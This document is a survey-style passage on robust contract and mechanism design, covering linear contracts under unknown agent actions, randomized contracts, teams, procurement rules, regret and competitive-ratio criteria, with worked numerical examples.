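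The first condition is Richness. If a distribution of output is possible under a contract, so is every other distribution that has the same average output and pays the counterparty at least as much on average. The principal therefore cannot rule out that the counterparty will game the contract.

The other condition, Responsiveness, applies when the contract changes. If the new contract pays at least as much as the old one for every distribution on the old list, and no more than the old one for some distribution that was not on it, then that distribution must stay off the new list.

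The bonus of 60 for an output of 100 or more illustrates the proof. Its worst case was an average output of 33.3 with average pay of 20, or 60% of output. By Richness, the counterparty also takes the largest fraction of output in the worst case. A contract that always pays 60% of output therefore pays at least as much as the bonus for every distribution on the list. For average outputs below 33.3, it pays no more than the bonus might have paid. By Responsiveness, average output now cannot fall below 33.3, so the principal still gets at least 40% of 33.3.

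Neither Richness nor Responsiveness is enough alone. In the textbook problem, where the principal knows all the agent's actions, Responsiveness holds but Richness does not, and the best contract is usually not linear. Walton and Carroll also prove that if a slightly stronger form of Richness holds but Responsiveness fails between two contracts worth considering, then for some way of valuing the outputs, a nonlinear contract beats every linear one.

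### A supervisor in the middle

Suppose the principal can pay only a supervisor, who then writes her own contract with the agent. Linear contracts remain best if the supervisor knows exactly what the agent can do, and also if she may know more than the principal but still judges contracts by their worst case. In both models, the principal has to allow for a supervisor who has found a costless action and pays the agent nothing for it. Such a supervisor responds to incentives just as a single agent would.

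The result fails if the supervisor knows exactly as much as the principal and is equally cautious. In Walton and Carroll's example, the agent's known actions are producing 105 at a cost of 50, producing 75 at a cost of 32, and doing nothing.

| Contract with the supervisor | Action she aims for | Share of her pay that she passes on | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of output | The one that yields 75 | 80% | 5 |
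| 70 for an output of 105, otherwise nothing | The one that yields 105 | 85% | 5.42 |

The best linear contract pays the supervisor two thirds of output. The bonus also pays her two thirds when output is 105, but it stops her from aiming for an output of 75. The supervisor therefore gives the agent stronger incentives, which protect the principal better against unknown actions. To get the same effect with a linear contract, the principal would have to pay the supervisor more than 79% of output, and the principal's guarantee would be below 4.9.

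Responsiveness fails here. A 15% chance of an output of 105, with zero output otherwise, pays the supervisor the same under both contracts, but this distribution can arise only under the linear contract.

### Choosing the contract by lottery

Carroll suspected that a principal could raise her guarantee by choosing the contract at random. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proved that she can whenever the best single contract pays the agent a positive share of output. She tosses a coin between that share and a slightly smaller one, and the agent sees which contract he has before he acts.

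In the running example, the known action yields 100 and costs the agent 25, and the best single share is 50%, which guarantees the principal 25. Suppose the principal tosses a coin between shares of 50% and 30%. The worst case is a free action that yields just over 50 for the 50% share, and one that yields just over 16.7 for the 30% share. But these two worst cases cannot occur together. If both free actions exist, the agent prefers the one that yields 50 even with a share of 30%, because it pays him 15 instead of 5. The principal then keeps 25 under the 50% share and 35 under the 30% share, which is 30 on average.

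The principal gets slightly more than before if the more productive action costs 3, so that the agent takes it only with the larger share. The action must then yield 56, more than if it were free, for the agent to choose it over the known one. With a share of 30%, the agent would earn 13.8 from it, so he switches to a free action only if that yields at least 46. The principal's average payoff is then 30.1.

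The two shares must not be too far apart. If the coin toss is between 50% and 20%, the agent might have an action that yields 83.3 and costs 16.7. He takes it with a share of 50% but has no reason to with a share of 20%, so the principal may get nothing half the time, and her guarantee is only 20.8.

In *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) found the best lottery. In the example, it draws the agent's share α between 0 and 61.8%, with density proportional to 1/(1 − α). The average share is 36%, but the agent gets more than half with probability 28%.

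The guarantee follows from how the agent's earnings grow with his share. If e(α) is average output when his share is α, his earnings grow at the rate e(α) as α rises. He earns at most zero with no share, so his earnings at 61.8% are at most the area under e(α) from 0 to 0.618. The known action would give him 61.8 − 25 = 36.8 at that share, so he earns at least 36.8, and the area is at least 36.8 too. The principal keeps (1 − α)e(α) at each share, and the density 1/(0.961(1 − α)) cancels the factor 1 − α. Her average profit is therefore the area divided by 0.961, which is at least 38.2.

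In general, the best guarantee is the largest value over α of

U(α) / ln(1/(1 − α)),

where U(α) is the most the agent can earn from the known actions with a share α. With one known action, this is the same maximisation as for the random price that a seller should charge when she knows only the average value.

No lottery over contracts can guarantee the principal more than 38.2 here. The agent might have actions that lead him, when offered a share α of output, to produce 38.2/(1 − α) on average, up to a maximum of 100. The principal then keeps 38.2 at any share up to 61.8%, and Kambhampati and colleagues show that no other contract earns her more. A random menu of contracts would not raise this guarantee either.

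| Cost of the known action (average output 100) | Guarantee of the best single share | Guarantee of the best lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 86.2 |
| 4 | 64 | 73.1 |
| 25 | 25 | 38.2 |
| 64 | 4 | 11.3 |

The ratio between the two guarantees grows without limit as the cost approaches the output. The lottery can also help the agent. Suppose he has a second known action that is free and yields 31.25. The best single contract then pays him nothing and guarantees the principal 31.25. The best lottery still guarantees her 38.2, and it almost always gives him a positive share.

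Every contract in this lottery is linear. Kambhampati and colleagues prove that, for any lottery over finitely many contracts, replacing each contract with a suitable linear one and keeping the probabilities the same gives a guarantee at least as good. The worst case assigns an action to each contract, and under that contract the agent must not prefer an action assigned to another. The proof replaces the contracts one by one with straight lines that lie on or above them, as in Carroll's proof. The order matters because changing one contract can affect what the agent does under the others. A suitable order exists because the agent's preferences for actions assigned to other contracts need not form a cycle. For example, suppose two contracts are equally likely and, under each, the agent preferred the action assigned to the other. Swapping the two actions would make him better off and the principal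 worse off, so the original actions could not have been the worst case.

Whether the lottery helps the principal depends on when the agent's options are settled. If they could depend on the result of the coin toss between 50% and 30%, she would have to count on the worst case for each share separately. These worst cases are 25 and 11.7, which average 18.3, less than the 25 she is guaranteed by always offering 50%. Kambhampati accepts that a principal might see her uncertainty this way and would then have no use for a lottery. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a lottery drawn just before she makes the offer should not affect what the agent is able to do. That seems right for a worker whose skills and tools already exist, but it is less clear for an agent who has time to find new ways to exploit the contract.

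### Teams

With several agents, pay schemes can set them against one another. Suppose joint output can be 0, 100 or 200. Agent 1 gets 50 if output is at least 100, and agent 2 gets 50 only if it is 200. Their known actions produce 200 with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise, so each expects to be paid 25. Now suppose each also has a free action that the principal does not know about:

| | Agent 2 takes his known action | Agent 2 takes his new action |
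|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes his known action | Output 100; pay 25 and 25 | Output 0; pay 0 and 0 |
| Agent 1 takes his new action | Output 52; pay 26 and 0 | Output 2; pay 0.5 and 0.5 |

The figures are averages. Agent 1's new action pays him more whatever agent 2 does, because it replaces a chance of 200 with a slightly larger chance of 100. Agent 2 then earns nothing from his known action and switches as well. The only equilibrium has an average output of 2, and similar actions could bring it arbitrarily close to zero, so the principal loses the guarantee.

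This cannot happen if each agent receives a fixed share of joint output, because any free action that raises one agent's pay also raises the other's. Dai and Toikka extended Carroll's model to teams in *Robust Incentives for Teams* (2022) and found that linear contracts again give the best guarantee. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, likewise describes robustness as selecting pay that is linear in joint output.

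Sharing output still leaves each agent tempted to let the others do the work. Suppose two agents have to bear costs of 12.5 each to produce 100. If their shares are α₁ and α₂, each agent's gain from changing his action is his share times the change in

average output − (agent 1's cost)/α₁ − (agent 2's cost)/α₂.

The actions that maximize this expression are therefore an equilibrium, and output there is at least 100 − 12.5/α₁ − 12.5/α₂. The principal's best choice is to give each agent 35.4%, which guarantees her 8.6 if they play this equilibrium. Her guarantee would be 25 with a single agent who bore the whole cost of 25, and zero with four agents who each bore 6.25.

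A lottery over linear contracts also helps with teams. Sometimes the principal is part of the team, like a franchisor who has to keep up the brand. Selling the agent all the output for a fee would then leave her no reason to work. *Robust contracting under double moral hazard* (Carroll and Bolte, 2023) studies this case without limited liability and finds that the best contract gives the agent a constant share of output in exchange for a fixed fee.

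### When only average results are known

Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018) proved in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* that a linear contract also has the highest guarantee when the principal knows the cost and average output of every action the agent can take, but not the distribution of output around that average.

If output is at most 200, the principal cannot rule out that every action produces either 0 or 200. In that case, any contract affects the agent only through what it pays for those two outputs, so a contract that follows the straight line through the two payments would lead to the same choices and the same profit. The principal earns that profit under the straight-line contract whatever the distributions are, because average pay under it depends only on average output. Its guarantee is therefore at least as high as the original contract's.

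In the running example, the best share is 25%, the same as for a principal who is sure of the agent's actions, rather than Carroll's 50%. Unlike Carroll's theorem, this one justifies assuming linear contracts in models with known actions, but only when the principal knows nothing about the distributions except their averages.

If an agent works on several tasks, there is no single lowest and highest result to draw a line between. For each level of effort, Zuo calculates the most that a contract could pay on average, over all distributions of results with the right averages, and then finds the effort for which this amount exceeds the agent's cost by the most. A flat surface that touches the maximum-pay surface at this point lies on or above the contract everywhere, and the agent would choose the same effort if the flat surface were his contract. Results may occur only where the two contracts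 meet, and then the original does no better than the flat one. The same method works when several principals share one agent.

Zuo also considers teams whose members know only the averages and are as pessimistic as the principal. If even one member's pay is not linear, nobody makes any effort in the only equilibrium that is robust in his sense. This result is stronger than the one in the two-agent example, but it relies on workers judging their own pay by the worst case.

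### What a linear contract can cost

These results compare contracts by their guarantees. A principal who knew all the distributions could do better than any linear contract, and the difference is what she gives up for simplicity. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which output is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal. The agent can do nothing, spend 1 to get 1 or 7 with equal probability, or spend 2 to get 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. The best linear contract earns her 3, while paying 3 for an output of 7 and nothing otherwise earns her 3.5.

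The shortfall can be much larger. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen proved that with n actions, the best contract earns at most n times as much as the best linear one, and that the ratio can come arbitrarily close to n. Their construction looks like this with three actions:

| Average output | Cost | Smallest share that makes the agent choose it | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
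| 100 | 98.01 | 99% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 9,997.02 | 99.99% | 1 |

Every linear contract earns the principal at most 1, but the last action creates a surplus of 2.98 after costs. If output is informative enough about which action the agent took, another contract can earn the principal nearly all of that surplus.

The example needs outputs that differ by a factor of 10,000 and a last action that costs almost as much as it produces. The paper also shows that the worst ratio grows only with the logarithm of the spread in average outputs, and only with the logarithm of the spread in costs. A linear contract can therefore do very badly only if there are many actions and both spreads are wide. Most jobs probably don't meet these conditions, although the losses in ordinary cases can still be worth avoiding for someone with good data.

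### Agents who make small mistakes

All the results so far assume that the agent always picks his best action. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that he might take any action that leaves him less than δ short of his best payoff. The principal knows all the actions and their distributions, and plans for the agent to take whichever of these near-best actions is worst for the principal.

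The textbook contract is fragile because its 25% share makes the agent in the example only just willing to take the known action. If he overlooks gains of less than 1, he may do nothing. Raising his share to 26% makes the gain exactly 1, which he notices, and the principal keeps 74 instead of 75.

For the general case, Bacchiocchi and colleagues shift every payment a fraction k of the way towards what the output is worth to the principal. An action that would have reduced her profit by more than δ/k under the old contract now lowers the agent's payoff by more than δ, so he avoids it. In exchange, she gives up a fraction k of her profit. If all rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, choosing k = √δ limits her total loss to 2√δ − δ, which is 0.19 for δ = 0.01. Some problems with many actions come close to this loss, so no smaller bound holds in general.

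The shift makes the agent's interests more like the principal's, but it does not make the contract linear. When δ is very small, the problem is almost the textbook one and, as there, the best contract is usually not linear. Carroll's guarantee still holds with a small adjustment. If the agent gets half of the output and falls at most 1 short of his best payoff, he still earns at least 24 after costs, so the principal's half is at least 24 instead of 25.

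### Where another contract does better

Linear pay protects against unknown actions of every kind, so it can lose its advantage when the principal can rule some of them out. Suppose she is sure output will never be below 60. She can then offer a debt contract, which gives her the first 60 and lets the agent keep the rest. She gets 60 whatever he does, and he earns 15 from the known action. If she offered him half of output, he might prefer a free action that yields 60, which would leave her with 30. She could also secure 60 by paying him nothing, but he would have no reason to produce more.

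In *Contracting with Unknown Technologies*, Antić (2021) studies more general limits on the unknown actions. He finds that equity, a fixed share, can be efficient when the principal's uncertainty is large, and debt can be efficient at the opposite extreme. Debt is also best in a model where the agent searches through projects one after another instead of choosing an action once. Carroll's theorem alone would not explain why many start-ups and small firms raise money through debt. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite work by Antić and Georgiadis and by Burkett and Rosenthal in which the principal learns from data and the best single contract is not linear.

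Risk aversion bends the contract too. Suppose the agent gets utility u(w) from pay w, minus the cost of his effort. An early version of Carroll's paper showed that the best single contract then satisfies

u(w(y)) = α(y − w(y)) + β,

with α and β at least zero. His utility, instead of his pay, is now a linear function of the principal's profit. If he can get a utility of at least V after costs from the known actions, her average profit is at least (V − β)/α, by the same steps as before.

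For example, let u(w) = √w, α = 0.1 and β = 0. The contract pays the agent 4 for an output of 24, 16 for 56, 36 for 96 and 100 for 200. His share rises from 17% to 50% because each extra unit of money is worth less to him than the last. Kambhampati shows that a lottery still raises the guarantee in this case, as long as α is positive.

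## Worst case against known prior: one purchase under several criteria

The auctions and contracts so far came from different models, which makes it hard to see what a designer gains and gives up by choosing a guarantee. This section compares several criteria on a single purchase. A buyer values q units of a good at 2√q. A single seller can supply any amount at a cost of θ per unit. Only she knows θ, and the buyer estimates that it is uniform between 1 and 2.

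If the buyer knew θ, he would order q = 1/θ², the quantity at which the marginal value 1/√q equals the marginal cost θ. He would pay the seller her cost and keep the whole surplus of 2/θ − 1/θ = 1/θ, or 0.693 on average.

### Five ways to buy

David Baron and Roger Myerson found the best rule for a known prior in 1982. If the buyer orders q(θ) from a seller with cost θ, a seller whose cost is lower by a small amount ε could claim cost θ, take the same order and earn εq(θ) more than the seller with cost θ. The buyer must therefore leave a seller with cost θ a profit of at least the integral of q from θ to 2. Each unit he orders at cost θ raises the profit of every cheaper seller, and under the uniform prior a fraction θ − 1 of sellers are cheaper. The unit costs him θ + (θ − 1) = 2θ − 1 in all, so he orders 1/(2θ − 1)² and earns ½ ln 3 = 0.549 on average.

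Under this rule, the buyer orders less from high-cost sellers in order to pay low-cost sellers less. A seller with cost 2 supplies only 1/9 of a unit, although 1/4 would be efficient, and the buyer's payoff is then 0.444.

| How he buys | Average payoff if costs are uniform | Payoff at cost 1 | Payoff at cost 2 (the lowest) | Smallest share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron–Myerson orders | 0.549 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 67% |
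| Baron–Myerson orders, but never below 1/4 | 0.534 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 63% |
| 1/4 of a unit for 1/2, whatever the cost | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50% |
| Efficient orders, paying 2√q − 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50% |
| Any quantity, paying half its value | 0.347 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 50% |

No rule can guarantee the buyer more than 0.5, because trade with a seller whose cost is 2 creates a surplus of at most 0.5. Three rules in the table guarantee 0.5, as do infinitely many others. A rule has this guarantee if its orders never rise with the seller's cost and lie between 1/4 and the efficient quantity 1/θ², and if the buyer pays the least that keeps the seller honest and leaves no profit at cost 2. A buyer who cares only about the worst case is indifferent among these rules.

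The flat order and Baron and Myerson's orders with a floor of 1/4 both guarantee the buyer 0.5, but if the uniform prior is right, the flat order loses him 0.049 on average compared with Baron and Myerson's rule, while the floor loses him only 0.015, or less than 3%. If every seller turns out to have a cost of 2, he gets 0.5 with the floor instead of 0.444 without it. The floor raises his payoff whenever the cost is above about 1.68. It lowers his payoff by 0.042 whenever the cost is below 1.5, because the larger orders from expensive sellers raise the profit of all cheaper ones. If costs were uniform between 1.5 and 2, he would average 0.500 with the floor and 0.489 without it.

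### A prior that someone else has to approve

Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2025), in *Robust Procurement*, derive the floor from a two-step procedure. The contract designer trusts an estimate but needs approval from an authority that does not. For example, oil and gas contracts often must remain viable at conservative prices. The authority approves only rules with the highest guarantee, and the designer then picks the one with the highest expected payoff under the estimate. A designer with doubts about her own estimate could follow the same two steps alone.

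When the value of the good is certain, the best rule on the approved list is Baron and Myerson's with a floor of 1/4. Every rule on the list orders exactly 1/4 at cost 2, since any other quantity wastes surplus there. Orders cannot rise with cost, so these rules never order less than 1/4. Baron and Myerson's rule with the floor is the best of all rules that meet this limit, and it is on the list because its payoff is at least 0.5 at every cost. An authority willing to accept 8/9 of the best guarantee would have approved Baron and Myerson's own rule, without the floor.

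If the value is also uncertain, the buyer may want smaller orders. If the estimate of 2√q could be up to 10% too high, the best guarantee falls to 0.405 and the floor to about 0.2. The same kind of rule is still best, with an expected payoff of 0.544 under the estimate. If the estimate could be 20% too high, the best guarantee is 0.32, and the rule with a floor no longer reaches it. At cost 1 and the low value, that rule would leave the buyer only 0.26, because he would order a full unit and pay the seller a profit of 0.34 on top of her cost. To reach 0.32, he has to order less from sellers with intermediate costs, which reduces the profit of the lowest-cost seller.

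If the good is sold to consumers, a regulator can set its price and let demand determine the quantity. Standard analysis favors this over setting the quantity whenever demand is uncertain. Mishra and colleagues find that price and quantity regulation have the same highest guarantee, but that the approved price can never exceed the highest cost. When the demand estimate could be 10% too high, a price cap of 2 makes the regulator buy 1/4 from expensive sellers under the estimated demand, compared with about 0.2 under quantity regulation. The expected payoff is 0.534 under price regulation and 0.544 under quantity regulation. Price regulation does better when demand is very uncertain and the markups in the Baron–Myerson rule are small.

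### Choosing without any prior

A buyer with no estimate can still discard the dominated rules in the table. A rule is dominated if another does at least as well at every cost and better at some. The orders with a floor dominate both the flat order and the efficient orders, which pay 0.5 at every cost. They also dominate paying half the value if costs are certain to lie between 1 and 2. Even the flat order dominates paying half the value.

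Economists have worked out which mechanisms survive the test that Börgers, Li and Wang proposed. *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) studies a principal who does not know an agent's capabilities, and finds that the undominated mechanisms are exactly those of a form that is optimal for some distribution of capabilities. In *Undominated monopoly regulation* (2024), the set of undominated rules grows as the regulator puts more weight on the firm's profit. The test is weak on its own because it does not compare a loss at one cost with a gain at another. For example, Baron and Myerson's rule is undominated, but its guarantee is only 0.444.

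Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, extends worst-case caution to cases that are nearly as bad. The designer compares mechanisms using an ordered list of beliefs, with each later belief used only to break ties under the earlier ones. If the first belief covers only worst cases, an optimal mechanism is one with the highest guarantee. If every case also appears somewhere in the list, the mechanism must be undominated as well. Kambhampati's strictest requirement, proper robustness, is that worse cases always come earlier. A mechanism that meets it maximizes the payoff in its worst case, then in its second-worst case, and so on.

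Suppose the cost can only be 1, 1.5 or 2, with equal probability.

| How he buys | Payoff at cost 1 | Payoff at cost 1.5 | Payoff at cost 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 of a unit for 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Baron–Myerson orders with the floor | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.583 |
| Efficient orders | 0.653 | 0.542 | 0.500 | 0.565 |

The flat order is now the only dominated rule of the three. Efficient orders are properly robust because they have the highest second-lowest payoff. Once the buyer has settled the terms for cost 2, he has to leave a seller with cost 1.5 a profit of 0.125, so his best option is to create the largest surplus with her and keep the rest. The same reasoning then applies at cost 1. In the lecture slides *Robust Contract Design*, Pavan presents the proof that, in procurement with any finite list of costs, the only properly robust rule is efficient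 orders with the lowest payments that keep sellers honest.

The restriction to a finite list matters a great deal here. If the possible costs are evenly spaced from 1 to 2 and equally likely, the results are:

| Number of possible costs | Efficient orders, payoff at cost 1 | Efficient orders, average | Orders with the floor, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.653 | 0.565 | 0.583 |
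| 5 | 0.585 | 0.532 | 0.558 |
| 11 | 0.536 | 0.513 | 0.543 |
| 101 | 0.504 | 0.501 | 0.535 |
| No limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.534 |

With 101 possible costs, efficient orders raise the buyer's payoff by about 0.00001 at the second-highest cost, 1.99, but lower it by about 0.125 at cost 1. As the gaps between possible costs shrink to zero, the gain disappears and efficient orders become a dominated rule. The case for them therefore depends on sizable gaps, but a real seller's cost could usually be anything in a range. Kambhampati compares Mishra and colleagues' rule with the undominated rules in his own model, which may also distort orders in the middle of the range.

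The beliefs that make efficient orders optimal are also extreme. The buyer is almost certain that the cost is 2, thinks 1.5 far less likely, and thinks 1 far less likely still. With those beliefs, it is never worth cutting a high-cost seller's order to pay a lower-cost seller less.

In auctions with dominant strategies, Kambhampati again finds that proper robustness leads to efficiency. The highest bidder wins and, unless there is a tie, pays an amount between the second-highest bid and the next possible bid. But the result fails for a public good. Suppose a profit-maximizing firm can build something that costs 1.5, and each of three people values it at either 0 or 1. Building is efficient if at least two people value it at 1. Under the efficient rule, if all three do, no single report changes the decision, so the firm can't charge anyone and loses 1.5. The properly robust rule is to build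 with probability 3/7 if exactly two people value the good, and for certain if all three do. The firm earns 3/14 in both cases. With 100 people and a cost of 50, the firm builds with probability below one in a million when 80 people value the good.

### Regret

A seller who knows only that a buyer's value is between 0 and 1 cannot guarantee any revenue, so maximizing worst-case revenue does not help her choose a price. Bergemann and Schlag proposed in 2008 that she minimize her largest possible regret, which here is the buyer's value minus what he pays. Their solution is to draw a random price p between 1/e ≈ 0.368 and 1, with density 1/p.

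A buyer with a value v above 1/e pays v − 1/e on average, so the seller's regret is 1/e. A buyer with a lower value buys nothing, and her regret is his value, which is below 1/e. No pricing rule guarantees a lower maximum regret, because the probability of a value of at least p might be 1/(ep) for every p from 1/e to 1. Every price then earns at most 1/e, while the value averages 2/e, so her average regret is at least 1/e. The random prices come from the same family as those of a seller who knows the average value, but the lowest price is 1/e, or about 0.368, compared with 0.187 when the known average is 0.5. The regret rule favors higher prices because the seller has the most to lose when values are high.

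In *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, Guo and Shmaya (2019) apply regret to the regulation of a firm whose costs and demand the regulator does not know. The regulator's payoff is consumer surplus plus a fraction α of the firm's profit. Regret is then the surplus lost because the firm produces the wrong amount, plus 1 − α times the firm's profit.

Suppose no consumer values the good at more than 1 and the regulator caps the price at k. If everyone values the good at 1 and production is free, the firm charges k and earns k, so regret is (1 − α)k. If the firm has a fixed cost of k, it may not produce, and regret is 1 − k. The two regrets are equal at k = 1/(2 − α). When profit does not count (α = 0), the cap is 1/2, and no other policy does better. When profit counts as much as consumer surplus (α = 1), the regulator has no reason to limit the price and wants the firm to sell more. The best policy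 then tops up the firm's price to 1 on each unit, but limits the total subsidy to 0.206 so that the firm does not produce far too much just to collect it.

Guo and Shmaya prefer regret to the lowest payoff because consumers might value the good at less than it costs, which makes the regulator's lowest payoff zero or less under any policy. A regulator can do nothing about such markets, and Guo and Shmaya think it should aim to protect surplus where there is some. They also cite an argument by the statistician Leonard Savage about groups whose members agree on the payoffs but not on the probabilities. If such a group minimizes its largest regret, no member will think the decision is a serious mistake.

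In the procurement example with costs between 1 and 2, the largest regret is 0.333 with Baron and Myerson's orders, 0.375 with the floor and 0.5 with the other three rules. The floor protects the buyer when there is little surplus but leaves the buyer worse off when there is a lot.

### A share of whatever can be gained

A buyer might also know nothing about the range of costs. In *Procurement without Priors*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025) have the buyer pay the seller a constant fraction of what the good is worth to him. They judge this rule by the smallest share of the surplus it can leave him. The highest such share that any rule can guarantee is called the competitive ratio.

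If the buyer pays √q, half of his value for q units, a seller with cost θ supplies 1/(4θ²) units. The buyer keeps 1/(2θ), which is half of the maximum surplus 1/θ, whatever the cost. The seller's profit is a quarter of that surplus, and the remaining quarter is lost because she supplies less than the efficient quantity.

No other rule always secures half. Suppose a rule pays a fraction z of the value at some quantity, and this fraction falls as the quantity rises. The seller then earns less from a little extra output than she would if the buyer always paid z. So at the cost where she chooses this quantity, a constant fraction z would lead her to supply more, and the buyer would keep the same fraction of a larger value. Since a constant fraction never secures more than half, the original rule leaves him with less than half at that cost. Bergemann and colleagues extend the argument to rules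 where the fraction does not fall.

The best fraction depends on how quickly the value of extra units declines. If the buyer values q units at q^σ/σ, he should pay a fraction σ of that value. He can then always keep σ^(σ/(1−σ)) of the surplus, which falls towards 1/e as σ approaches 1. If the seller's cost per unit can also rise with quantity in an unknown way, the buyer in the example should pay 41.4% of his value, which guarantees him 41.4% of the surplus. The worst case is a seller whose first units cost nothing.

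Paying half can do better than the other rules in the table at the start if the cost falls outside the assumed range, though it looks like a poor choice within it. If the cost is 4, the seller refuses every other rule and the buyer gets nothing, while paying half earns the buyer 0.125. If the cost is 0.5, paying half earns him 1 and the others earn him at most 0.667. A constant share is also nearly the Baron–Myerson rule for a different prior. If costs were uniform between 0 and a very high maximum, a unit would cost the buyer 2θ in all, and he would order 1/(4θ²).

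Guo and Shmaya reach the same contract by minimizing regret. According to Pavan, if the regulator knows demand and gives no weight to profit, the rule with the smallest regret pays the firm half of what consumers gain from its output.

Computer scientists have judged auctions by ratios since about 2000, a habit they took from the study of algorithms, which have to work on inputs of any size. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, compares the criteria for a seller who knows only that a buyer's value is between 1 and some maximum. With a maximum of 100, the results are:

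| The seller chooses her price to have | Lowest revenue | Smallest share of the buyer's value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest lowest revenue | 1 | 1% | 99 |
| The highest smallest share | 0.18 | 17.8% | 82.2 |
| The lowest largest regret | 0 | 0% | 36.8 |

The seller maximizes her lowest possible revenue by charging 1. To maximize the share of the buyer's value she is guaranteed, she charges 1 with probability 0.178 and otherwise draws a higher price with density 0.178/p, so that a buyer with any value v pays 0.178v on average. Hartline argues that only the share criterion is useful when values can have any scale. The lowest revenue of every rule falls towards zero as values do, and regret grows without limit as values grow. He also thinks a share is a natural way to assess a convenient rule that is slightly worse than the best one, since sellers already pay sites like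 eBay a percentage for their services.

A standard objection to ratios is that they depend on where zero is. A seller who earns 1 when 4 was possible gets 25%, but if she also has 10 from elsewhere, she has 11 out of a possible 14, or 79%, for the same decision. Hartline replies that in these problems zero has a clear meaning, such as no sale or no trade.

Comparing mechanisms by ratio also shows that a designer without a prior can lose a lot by asking people to report their information directly. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know their own value, and a coin toss decides which of them makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Hartline's review shows that this secures at least half of the gains from trade that a designer with a known prior could achieve, and later work shows that it also secures at least 37% of all the possible gains. Without a prior, no mechanism in which honest reporting is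 an equilibrium secures any fixed fraction. Whoever makes the offer uses what she knows about the other's likely values, and a designer who lacks that knowledge cannot build it into the rules.

### Is the worst case the one to plan for?

In *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, Brooks and Du defend the worst case as a way of finding good rules, without claiming that it is likely. An auction or procurement rule may last for years and has to cope with changing circumstances, so its designer should want what they call portability. In their view, private information is a problem for the designer because people can object to the rules by staying out and can exaggerate their objections, as a seller does when she overstates her cost. The hardest environments are those where such objections have the most force, so a rule that copes with them offers a lesson about incentives that applies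 elsewhere. Brooks and Du point to Myerson's theory, which grew out of the hardest of his three examples.

A designer with good data would answer that she already knows her environment. In the example, she would see the floor as giving up 0.015 to protect against an error she does not expect to make. Mishra and colleagues allow for this view, since their designer uses the estimate for every choice that the guarantee does not determine. The loss rises to 0.049 for a buyer who stops at the guarantee and chooses the flat order.

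Bergemann and colleagues make a different complaint, which concerns uncertainty about costs rather than worst cases in general. In the procurement example, the worst case is the highest cost on the buyer's list, where there is the least to gain. The buyer could therefore pay the seller his full value minus 1/2 and still have the best possible guarantee. If her cost were 2.1, she would refuse, and he would get nothing. The worst case over beliefs, as in Brooks and Du's auctions, or over how the values of several goods are correlated, is difficult for the designer but does not reduce the total surplus. Bergemann and colleagues accept that maximizing the guarantee in these settings often leads to clear and simple rules.
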